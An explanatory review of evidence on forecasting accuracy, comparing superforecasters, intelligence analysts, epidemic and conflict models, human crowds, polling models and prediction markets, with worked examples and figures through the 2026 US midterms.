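Suppose three participants put the chance of a ceasefire at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the last counts double because of a better record. The plain average is 70% and the weighted average is 72.5%. Extremizing by squaring the odds then raises the forecast to 87%. If the ceasefire happens, the squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.09 for the plain average. If it doesn't, the squared error is 0.76, compared with 0.49. Weighting moves the forecast by under 3 points and extremizing by about 15, so the result depends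 mostly on the assumption behind extremizing, that the participants hold different evidence.

The top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, did not slip back towards the average, although some experts the project consulted had expected their luck to run out. They worked in five teams of 12, and in the second year their averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth. Tetlock and colleagues caution that being called superforecasters might have helped them, just as pupils can do better when their teachers expect them to, but this had not yet been tested.

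### The 30% claim

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Many people repeated the claim, usually as proof that superforecasters with an internet connection beat the CIA.

The study people cite for this claim came later and made a different comparison. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three co-authors compared the project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The market ran on the agencies' classified network from 2010 to 2020. Some 4,300 participants made about 190,000 forecasts, trading for points rather than money (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic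 Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

Goldstein's comparison had four parts, which technicalities and colleagues separated out. Lower scores are better.

| Forecasters | How their forecasts were combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | Prediction market | 0.23 |
| The project's volunteers, superforecasters included | All Surveys Logit | 0.15 |
| The project's volunteers | Prediction market | About as good as the analysts' market |
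| The project's volunteers | Plain average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |

The figure of 34.7% that Good Judgment, the project's successor company, now gives comes from the drop from 0.23 to 0.15. But most of the volunteers in the winning pool were not superforecasters. The company confirmed to the reviewers that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, although a 2017 article by Mellers and others had described the result as a win for them.

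The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. When both used a market, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which is not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts would have been less accurate than the analysts' market. The analysts' forecasts would plausibly also have improved under the project's formula, but Goldstein's team did not try this.

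Two smaller problems affect the 34.7%. Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit as the best method after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor, though several other formulas came within 2%. The scoring rule also averaged each question's daily scores over the days the question stayed open. If a question asks whether a minister will resign within 100 days, the first day's forecast makes up half the score if the minister resigns on day 2, but only a hundredth if the minister stays. Forecasters can therefore gain by stating early probabilities higher than they believe. The project rewarded poll participants by this rule, while both markets used another, so the rule may account for some of the gap.

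Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, replied to the review. They accept that nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that the pool was mixed. But they argue from an indirect comparison that a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market. In the project's fourth year, a superforecaster-only market was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions, and All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market the year before.

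This argument is better than the original claim because it compares two markets. But it depends on the result carrying over to a different year's questions, and it compares a selected group with an unselected one. The top 2% of the 4,300 people who used the analysts' market would be 86 people, enough for several elite teams, and they might have done as well as the superforecasters or better. So the evidence supports selecting and combining forecasters well, but is much weaker on whether to select them from inside or outside the agencies.

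Ignatius's source is still unknown. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when the column appeared, and suggest that Ignatius may have used the previous year's data.

### Were the analysts specialists?

Analysts chose which questions to answer in their market, so they may not have kept to their specialties. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a report on government forecasting, raised this problem in the discussion of Arb's review. An analyst who covers the Horn of Africa might have bet only on questions about that region, or might have treated the market as a break from work and bet on the rouble. If many did the latter, Goldstein's team in effect compared two crowds of generalists, one of which had access to secret information. Ruhl also cites experiments in which people trusted information more because it was secret, so access to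 intercepts could have made the analysts' forecasts worse if they gave the intercepts too much weight.

Evidence on analysts doing their ordinary work is mixed. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified prediction market with 41 intelligence reports on more than 30 regions. The reports mostly used words such as "likely", so readers converted 99 forecasts into numbers. The market's probabilities were on average about 11 percentage points closer to the outcome. Professionals made both sets of forecasts, but only the market pooled their judgments, so this is further evidence for combining forecasts but not for relying on generalists.

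The study may not be good evidence for combining. David Mandel objects in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the market's users had volunteered, so they may have been better than average at putting numbers on things. He also found that the readers who were best at forecasting the events themselves produced the most accurate versions of the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure is rough because there were only five readers, but it suggests that the study partly measured the readers' skill instead of the report authors' skill.

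Analysts looked much better than the experts in Tetlock's book when their wording could be converted into probabilities. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and could assign probabilities to 2,013 of them. Those forecasts were well calibrated and separated events that happened from events that didn't. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, which extremizing is designed to correct. The other 1,609 forecasts had no usable probability, so an official could not have compared them with a fixed threshold for action, however good the judgment behind them.

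Generalists do worst when the decisive evidence isn't public. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine as "notable", and later as "very high". Leech and Yagudin report that Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is a single case, and people remember it because the crowd was slow. But satellite images and intercepts can settle a question about troop movements, which they can't do for next year's election, and officials usually know which kind of question they are asking.

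The agencies made little use of either crowd. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the platforms. One estimated that the classified market had appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its lifetime, and none knew of a report that had used the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. The interviewees were also asked how to make such programmes last, and many gave more than one answer. Bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no career reason to use a tool that devalues their expertise, were cited by 60%. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities was cited by 56%, and doubts or ignorance about the platforms' accuracy by 48%. Only 8% mentioned that the forecasts come without reasons.

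### Models of armed conflict

Some political outcomes, such as deaths in armed conflict, recur often enough to model. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts these deaths, which occur month after month, and VIEWS, an academic project that forecasts armed conflict, uses the counts to test specialist models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) invited research teams to predict the number of deaths and say how uncertain they were. Each prediction was a set of possible death tolls, with more of them at the values the team considered more likely.

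A set of possible death tolls is more useful to an official than a single number. Suppose a model gives 100 possible tolls for a country next March, of which 95 are zero and five are 800. The average is 40 deaths, a toll to which the model assigns almost no probability. The most likely toll is zero, and an aid agency relying on that number would do nothing. The full set shows a 5% chance of a serious war, which the agency can weigh against the cost of moving supplies early. Conflict forecasters had not generally produced probability distributions before, and an earlier VIEWS competition had required only forecasts of the change in deaths.

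*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes one team's entry in a forecasting competition. Teams had to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for every country and every month from July 2024 to June 2025, so they could not tune a model on past wars and then count its fit to those wars as successful prediction. The team used a Markov model, which treats a country as being in one of several conditions, such as peace or war, and estimates the chance of moving from one to another each month.

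A forecast of "no change" in battle deaths is hard to beat because most countries have none in most months. A model can prove useful only in the few places where fighting starts, spreads or stops, much as the Virginia modellers' work did with Delta.

Statistical models beat individual experts in Tetlock's book, which is some reason to take them seriously. Leech and Yagudin say that later studies found the best human forecasters did better than such models. They expect models to do well on smooth trends with plenty of clean data, and badly against an adversary who reacts to predictions. By that reasoning, models should be better suited to forecasting monthly death counts in a long war than whether a government will invade its neighbour.

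The VIEWS challenge ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show whether a crowd would do better. A fair comparison would require the same countries and months and, most importantly, the same deadline. The Good Judgment Project scored forecasts daily and let its volunteers revise them as news came in, while a VIEWS team's forecast for June 2025 was a year old when the month ended. A crowd that forecast the same deaths in May 2025 would have a large advantage unrelated to being generalists.

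IARPA later also ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, for systems that combine people and machines. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, from work by SAGE, one of the competition's teams, covers how to choose the human forecasters by past performance and individual differences. AI forecasters are now tested on some of the same questions as the conflict models. ForecastBench includes casualty counts in ongoing conflicts, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and considers such questions unlike the novel situations its clients ask about.

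## Epidemics and other processes with quick feedback

Teams that forecast Covid deaths for the US government mostly looked one to four weeks ahead, saw what happened and forecast again the next week, whereas teams in the VIEWS challenge had to forecast deaths in war up to a year ahead. The Covid teams also knew the mechanism, since every infection comes from an earlier one. If specialist models have an advantage anywhere, it should be on questions like these. They have usually had one on deaths and hospital admissions, but small groups of people have matched or beaten them on new cases.

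### From a reproduction number to a case count

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. A compartmental model, such as the University of Virginia's, divides a population into groups and uses R to calculate how many people move between them each day.

A modeller might start with a region of ten million people, of whom 1,000 are infectious. People stay infectious for five days on average and would each infect 0.3 others a day if nobody were immune. If a fifth of the population is immune, that rate falls by a fifth to 0.24 a day, so each infectious person infects 1.2 others over five days. This number is called R. On the first day the 1,000 infect 240 others and about 200 recover, so 1,040 people are infectious the next morning. Repeating this step gives growth of 4% a day and about 3,000 infectious people after four weeks. Growth stops when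 a third of the population is immune, because each infectious person then infects only one other. To forecast reported cases, the modeller multiplies new infections by the share that testing will find and shifts the result later by the usual reporting delay.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on R. If R is 1.4, the number of infectious people grows by 8% a day, and a forecast that assumes 1.2 will be 23% too low after one week and 65% too low after four. R also changes when people become more cautious or a new variant arrives, and the equations don't predict those changes.

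*Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) shows that a simple mechanistic model can work when R holds steady. It fitted a model with two unknowns, R and the average size of the first clusters of infection, to the start of California's 2024–25 flu season. The estimated R was 1.20, and the model's projection captured the rapid rise in hospital admissions at the end of December. The model did not account for growing immunity, so it suited only the early part of the season.

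A statistical model forecasts from patterns in past data without simulating how infections spread. It might learn that a 20% rise in one week usually precedes a 10% rise in the next, and apply that to the latest count. Such models can also use data on travel, doctor visits or symptoms that people report online (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022, *Chimeric forecasting*). Compartmental models, which do simulate the spread, are often better at long-range forecasts and at predicting the effects of a new policy.

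### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts from any team willing to submit them in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. For each week and place, a team predicting deaths gave 23 points of a probability distribution, so officials could see the bad outcomes as well as the likely one. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble, which the CDC published every week.

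The hub used the weighted interval score instead of the Brier score. It rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome, and lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives a 50% range of 400 to 600 deaths, and 300 people die. The score for that range is its width, 200, plus four times the 100 by which it missed, for a total of 600. A range of 250 to 650 would have scored only its width, 400, because it contains the outcome. The full score combines the scores for all of a team's ranges with the error of its middle estimate.

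Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined (ensemble) forecast had 39% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. So knowing how a disease spreads did not guarantee beating the baseline. The top models included some that modelled how the disease spreads and some that mostly fitted curves, and extra data such as travel records did not reliably help.

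The best single model was almost as good as the ensemble, with an error 37% below the baseline's. But different models led in different phases of the pandemic, and nobody could have picked the best one in advance. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts and was the only one to beat the baseline in every state. From July 2020, the ensemble took the median of the submissions at each of the 23 points. More complex formulas were slightly more accurate but more erratic.

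Forecast accuracy fell quickly at longer horizons. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times more. The baseline got worse even faster, so more models beat it four weeks ahead (19) than one week ahead (11).

The models were weakest around turning points, predicting too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Averaging couldn't fix this because most models were wrong in the same direction. The hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for any change in policy or behaviour, but only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change.

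Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models on turning points alone. A model that predicts a surge every week will look accurate when one arrives, but an official who followed it would have kept surge wards open all year.

### Flu seasons and models built with AI

The CDC has run a similar exercise for flu, called FluSight, since 2013. Its results vary a good deal between seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline on hospital admissions in 2021–22, against 12 of 18 in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth the following season. By 2024–25, the CDC had enough forecasts from 38 models to evaluate them, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

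The CDC's flu ensemble gives no extra weight to models with better records. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) explains why that is a reasonable default. During the pandemic, weighting models by past performance worked well for forecasting deaths, where each model's skill was fairly stable, but less well for cases, where a model that did well one week often did badly the next.

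A flu model's ranking in a single season can mean little, as the results of Influpaint, an AI model, show. It forecasts the remaining weeks of a flu season with a technique for filling in missing parts of an image. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24, when its 90% prediction ranges contained the outcome only 72% of the time. After changes to the method, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25 on average error but 11th on error relative to the baseline.

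AI can also write the specialist model. In 2025 Google described a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them on past data and keeps improving the best ones. It produced 14 models that outperformed the CDC's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Google ran that comparison on weeks whose outcomes were already known. Influpaint's test was harder because its forecasts were submitted before the outcomes were known.

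### Who was in the crowds

In several studies, people forecast the same numbers as the hubs' models. The largest body of work comes from a group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues published *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) and a sequel, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024). McAndrew and colleagues collected similar forecasts in the US through two public forecasting platforms. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) tested a market on the 2025–26 flu season.

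| Study | Who forecast | What they competed against |
|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues, Germany and Poland | 32 people, mostly recruited at a disease-modelling centre; 17 called themselves experts | An ensemble of about five models |
| Bosse and colleagues, UK | 90 people, of whom 21 called themselves experts | The European hub's ensemble, about nine models for cases |
| McAndrew and colleagues, US | 391 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open | An ensemble drawn from 46 models |
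| *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines* | Traders in a prediction market | The FluSight models and their ensemble |

The crowd in the German and Polish study consisted largely of modellers working without their models, though people often cite the result as a win for crowds over models. A typical forecast combined predictions from six people, and the only two who forecast every week were two of the study's co-authors. The UK crowd was more mixed, although the study's authors still made 22% of the forecasts. Only the American study clearly tested generalists, and even it included 16 invited infectious-disease experts alongside the Metaculus users.

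### Cases

In Germany and Poland, from October 2020 to March 2021, the crowd's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead had 11% less error than the ensemble. A model that estimated R from recent counts and held it constant had 40% more error than the ensemble. When German cases peaked in November 2020, every method overshot, but the crowd corrected fastest, while the constant-R model kept projecting growth after it had stopped. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the crowd knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed.

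The crowd was badly overconfident, though. Its 90% ranges for cases four weeks ahead contained the true number only 38% of the time. The models' wider ranges would have been more useful to an official who needed to know how bad things might get, even though the crowd's middle estimates were closer.

In the UK in the summer of 2021, the crowd's forecasts two weeks ahead had 5% more error than the hub's ensemble when scored on case numbers, but 9% less when scored on the logarithms of those numbers, which measures proportional error. If 1,000 cases occur, forecasts of 500 and 2,000 are both wrong by a factor of two, but the plain score penalises the higher one twice as heavily. The crowd tended to forecast higher than the ensemble, which made it less accurate around the July peak and more accurate while cases were rising. The plain score suits someone staffing a testing centre, while the logarithmic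 score suits someone watching for the start of a wave. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble did better on both scores.

The hub's ensemble included the crowd's forecast, which probably made the gap between the two look smaller than it was, whichever was more accurate.

McAndrew and colleagues found that generalists' combined forecasts of US cases were about as accurate as the models' ensemble between January and June 2021. Individually, the generalists did worse than the models, so averaging must have removed more of their error. This suggests either that their mistakes differed more or that there were more generalists than models. Combining both groups gave better case forecasts than the models alone. The study covered only six forecasts of cases, in months when cases were mostly falling. Metaculus and the CDC's ensemble also did about equally well in the first Omicron wave.

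### Deaths and hospital admissions

Deaths follow cases after a delay, so recent case counts can be used to forecast deaths. Suppose 1% of people with a reported infection die, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after. If a country reported 14,000 cases last week and 20,000 this week, deaths in two weeks' time will be 70 from the first group and 100 from the second, or 170. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of R, the average number of people each case infects. Forecasting deaths three weeks ahead also requires predicting next week's cases.

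People are poor at doing this in their heads. In Germany and Poland, the crowd's forecasts of deaths two weeks ahead had 26% more error than the ensemble's. A model that used the delay between cases and deaths had 22% more error than the ensemble at that range, but it did worse than the crowd at three and four weeks, as the example would suggest. A model that estimated R from deaths alone had 79% more error than the ensemble.

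Including the delay model would still have improved the hub's ensemble at every range, while adding the crowd mostly made the death forecasts worse. McAndrew and colleagues likewise found that adding human forecasts to the models helped for cases but mostly not for deaths. Their crowd alone did about as well as the models on both.

The relationship between cases and deaths can also change. UK cases peaked on 17 July 2021, and both human forecasters and models predicted that deaths would fall about a month later, but deaths kept rising slowly. Vaccination had made infections less deadly, and the European football championship had probably shifted cases towards younger people. Bosse and colleagues also let participants forecast R, which a model converted into cases and deaths. The resulting case forecasts were about as accurate as direct ones, but the death forecasts had twice the error of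 the hub's ensemble. Participants could see the case numbers their R forecasts implied, but not the deaths, so they couldn't correct the death forecasts.

Generalists did worst on flu admissions. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines* ranked the 2025–26 market at the 17th percentile of FluSight submissions, below most individual models. It also found that the mixture of market and ensemble that would have scored best gave the market no weight. This is stronger evidence against the market than its rank, because a less accurate forecast can still improve a combination if its errors differ from those of the other forecasts.

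By contrast, an older study, *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017), combined the forecasts of 7 to 24 people for two US flu seasons and beat the models of the day. The same approach did slightly worse than models on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to the Americas. But the forecasters were a knowledgeable panel, not traders in an open market, and the models they beat are now a decade old.

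### Before the models exist

Early in an outbreak there may be no good model to consult. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed infectious-disease modellers weekly from mid-February to May 2020, starting before any large US modelling effort was public. About 19 answered each week, and the researchers averaged their probability distributions with equal weights.

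In mid-March 2020, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the experts' combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The toll by 31 December was about 337,000. The experts were also far too optimistic, but they gave a disaster a high enough probability to justify planning for one.

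The experts' forecasts of cases in the coming week improved quickly. Their middle estimate averaged 51% too low in the first four surveys and within 2.5% in the next nine, though overestimates and underestimates cancel in such an average. The researchers began sending the experts weekly feedback on 9 March, which is a plausible cause of the improvement, as feedback is of weather forecasters' unusually good calibration. But six of the nine later surveys came in April and May, after the growth in cases had slowed, which made the following week easier to predict.

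In early May the researchers also put the question about deaths in 2020 to Metaculus users, which allows a rare comparison between the combined forecasts of experts and those of generalists. The experts' middle estimate was 256,000 and the generalists' was 197,000. Both were too low, but both groups' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

Members of the public did much worse. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople four questions. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. The typical expert predicted 30,000 British deaths by the end of the year and the typical layperson 20,000; the official count was 75,346. For each question, participants also gave a range meant to have a 75% chance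 of containing the answer, so about three of each person's four ranges should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of an expert's ranges did, and 0.5 of a layperson's.

Combining the answers did not close the gap between experts and laypeople. The experts' pooled forecast had 22% less error on deaths and 10% less on infections, even compared with the laypeople who did best on a numeracy test. On the two questions about how many infected people would die, it had over 70% less error. Estimates of the fatality rate were already circulating, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that the experts knew them. So the experts' advantage was largest on what scientists had already partly measured, and smaller on how far the epidemic would spread. These laypeople had no forecasting record and little reason to try hard, so they are a poor stand-in for Metaculus users, let alone superforecasters.

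A tournament run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind attracted more committed people. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions on 19 diseases (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*). The typical forecaster did no better than someone who gave every answer equal odds. The combined forecast, which weighted people by their record and then moved the resulting probabilities closer to 0 or 1, had about half the error of equal odds and beat every individual on the questions used for the comparison.

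This is good evidence for combining forecasts but weak evidence about generalists, because 54% of the volunteers were public-health professionals and another 15% had other health backgrounds. The tournament also included no epidemic model. Seven of the ten best forecasters had health backgrounds, and the other three were experienced Hypermind forecasters with no health background. According to technicalities and colleagues, an unpublished extension of the study found that a crowd of skilled forecasters did about 3% better than a crowd of health professionals. An official could reasonably treat the two groups as equally accurate and ask whichever was easier to assemble.

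### Why crowds kept up on cases

New cases depend on what people are about to do, and a newspaper reader may know something about that before it shows up in the counts. *Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts* reports that adding survey answers about how well people were complying with Covid restrictions improved a model's forecasts of US cases one to three weeks ahead. Small errors in a model's estimate of R also grow quickly, so the models' forecasts were often poor, and the crowd could beat them just by noticing a lockdown quickly.

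Forecasting deaths or hospital admissions a couple of weeks ahead depends more on careful use of data that everyone already has than on knowing the news, because people who will die in two weeks have usually been infected already. A model can apply the right delay and update it with each day's reports, while a volunteer mostly extends the curve by eye.

Crowds also struggle to supply as many forecasts as health departments want. The 28 models that Cramer and colleagues compared made 556,050 predictions across states and weeks. Although the UK tournament offered prizes, a public leaderboard and weekly reminder emails, most of its 90 participants forecast only once, for a single country.

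## Elections

US elections attract many forecasters, whereas health departments struggle to get enough forecasts from volunteers. Modellers, traders and commentators mostly read the same published polls, so none of them has much private data. Presidential elections happen only once every four years, which leaves few outcomes to test forecasts against. Elections therefore show what a crowd can add when it works from the same evidence as the models, and how long it takes to tell whether the crowd or the models forecast better.

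### How a polling model works

A polling model is a specialist model that turns opinion polls into a probability of winning. Respondents to opinion polls say how they would vote, whereas those in the prediction polls of earlier sections say what they expect to happen. The modeller first averages recent polls to reduce random error.

A polling average describes opinion on the day of the polls, and early leads tend to shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, measured this using national polls from 1952 onwards. Typically, less than 40% of a candidate's margin above 50% in polls 200 days before the election lasted until the vote, compared with about 80% in polls on the last day. A candidate with 60% in April polls should therefore expect less than 54% in November, before correcting for which party holds the White House.

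Many modellers also use "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the governing party's record, which have tended to correlate with past results. If the polls in June put a candidate at 55% and a forecast from fundamentals alone is 51%, a model that weights them equally projects 53%. By November, most of the weight is on the polls.

The modeller must then decide how wrong the projection could be. Polls moved by about 9 points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign and by about 3 in 1988, according to *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024). A model that allows for too little movement will give probabilities that swing too much. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a sound probability shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, so a fall from 90% to 10% should be very unlikely. At most one in nine 90% favourites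 should fall that far. Nine tenths of the candidates who fall to 10% will lose, so if more than a ninth of the favourites did, more than a tenth of all the favourites would lose, and 90% would have been too high.

Finally, the modeller simulates the election thousands of times. For a presidential race, each simulation draws a polling error for every state, determines who wins it and adds up the votes in the Electoral College, the body of state delegates that formally elects the president. A candidate who wins 7,000 of 10,000 simulations has an estimated 70% chance of winning the election.

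### State errors that move together

Polls in different states tend to miss in the same direction. The Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman explains in Croucher (2026), *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, that if one party's supporters are less willing to answer surveys in one state, they tend to be less willing in other states too.

Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in each of two states, and polling leads have a typical error of 3 points. The candidate has about a 75% chance in each state. The chance of winning the election depends on whether the candidate needs one state or both, and how strongly the polling errors in the two states are correlated.

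| Correlation between the two errors | Candidate needs both states | Candidate needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |

Every row uses the same polls. A favourite who can lose one state and still be elected looks almost certain to win if the polling errors are independent, but much less certain if one bad poll means the other is probably bad too.

On the morning of the 2016 presidential election, Nate Silver's forecasting site, FiveThirtyEight, gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning. The New York Times gave her 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). All four had access to the same public polls. According to *What's gonna happen between now and November 5*, a key difference between election models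 is how much they allow for changes in opinion and for errors that the polls share. Opinion had no time left to change that morning, so the gap more likely came from the allowance for shared error. Sam Wang, a co-founder of the Princeton group, blamed a kind of error in state polls not seen in earlier presidential elections. But a modeller who estimates the shared error from a handful of past elections can easily set it too low.

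The same problem arose with the Senate in November 2026. The Democrats held 47 seats and needed 51. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) reports that they led in seven Republican-held seats, but that four of those leads were small enough to vanish if the polls missed as they had in 2020 or 2024. If each of the four leads independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of losing all four would be under 1%. Morris and Marriner's model put the chance of falling short of 51 seats at 21%, and much of the difference comes from allowing polling errors to be correlated across races.

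### The Iowa markets

In 1988 the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people could invest up to $500 of their own money in contracts on elections. In its vote-share market, a contract on a candidate who gets 44% of the vote pays 44 cents, so the price is a forecast of the candidate's vote share. In most years anyone could join, and the number of active traders on presidential elections ranged from 155 to 790. They were mostly young, white, well educated and male, so they were not representative of the electorate.

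*Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared market prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. The market price was closer to the result 74% of the time, and more than 100 days before the vote it was significantly more accurate than the polls in every election.

Erikson and Wlezien accept those figures but object that the comparison is unfair to polls, because traders forecast the election result while polls record preferences on the day they are taken. They therefore reduced each poll lead by the amount that leads had shrunk by election day in earlier elections.

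| Forecast of the vote, 1988–2004 | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Latest polls, unadjusted | 4.5 |
| Market price | 2.4 |
| Latest polls, adjusted | 2.1 |
| Average of a week's polls, adjusted | 1.7 |

The market also ran winner-take-all contracts on the popular vote, and on 87% of days the adjusted polls gave a more accurate probability than the contract price. Traders expected more surprises than campaigns usually bring. In 1996, the market price gave Bill Clinton an average chance of about 71% over the last 198 days of the campaign, while the adjusted polls gave him about 92%.

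Berg and her co-authors had good reason to use unadjusted polls, because many forecasting problems have no long history from which to estimate an adjustment. Erikson and Wlezien could estimate one because they had polls going back to 1952. In a country that has held only two free elections, an official would have to guess how much a lead will shrink, and the traders' guess might be better.

Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrected market prices and polls for known biases and found that the prices gave more accurate probabilities in the 2008 elections early in the campaign and in uncertain races. When Erikson and Wlezien corrected the prices in their own data, the polls still did better in four of the five elections. The difference may come from the method of correction or from 2008 itself, and one more election isn't enough to tell which.

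Betting prices can contain information that does not come from polls. Gamblers bet heavily on presidential elections outside the New York Stock Exchange long before scientific polling began. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, collected election-eve odds from 1880 to 2008. Before polls, the favourite won 13 of 14 elections, and the odds tracked the size of the victory about as well as later polls did.

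After polling began, betting odds tracked the polls. From 1936 to 2008, the odds had a correlation of 0.86 with the final polls but only 0.65 with the vote. In a regression that included both, the odds added no predictive power beyond the polls. When the polls wrongly showed Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman in 1948, Dewey's price was 89 cents. Election eve is a hard test for a market because little news remains to be priced in, and these data predate Polymarket and Kalshi, the two large platforms of recent elections.

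### Combining everything

An official can also average polls, markets and models instead of choosing one. Since 2004, the PollyVote project has averaged forecasts of the US presidential vote within each type of source and then across the types, which include polls, markets, statistical models and expert judgment. *Combining forecasts* (2014) explains that this should partly cancel the biases of the different methods.

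From 2004 to 2020, PollyVote missed the two-party vote by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the last 100 days of each campaign, according to *The PollyVote forecast for the 2024 US presidential election*. That error was smaller than for any of its component forecasts, though five elections is a short record.

Some forecasts add less to a combination than their number suggests. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) examined 452 expert forecasts from four presidential elections and found that the typical expert had 7% more error than a simple average of that day's polls. The experts followed the polls and made too little use of the fundamentals. But 62% of their forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the polls' error, so the experts had some knowledge the polls lacked. *Embrace the differences* (Graefe, 2023) presents PollyVote's record as evidence that combining works best when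 the forecasts draw on different information. By that standard, a fundamentals model that ignores polls is a more useful addition to a polling average than another expert who relies on them.

### 2024 and 2026

Prediction markets gained their reputation from the 2024 presidential election. Croucher recalls that on election morning traders favoured Donald Trump while the polls showed a toss-up, and Trump won. If the market price implied a 60% chance of a Trump win and a polling model gave 50%, the market would have a clearly better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25. But the result would have been only 1.2 times as likely under the market's forecast, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should afterwards favour the market by about 55 to 45.

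The November 2026 midterms gave the opposite result. On 3 August, a new model from the polling site FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House of Representatives and a 55% chance of winning the Senate (Morris 2026, *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic*). On 1 November, according to Croucher, Kalshi's prices implied chances of 92% and 69%, respectively, and Polymarket's implied 94% and 72%. The table gives the final forecasts, taken from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris 2026) and the polling company Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026).

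| Final forecast, November 2026 | Type | Democrats win House | Democrats win Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
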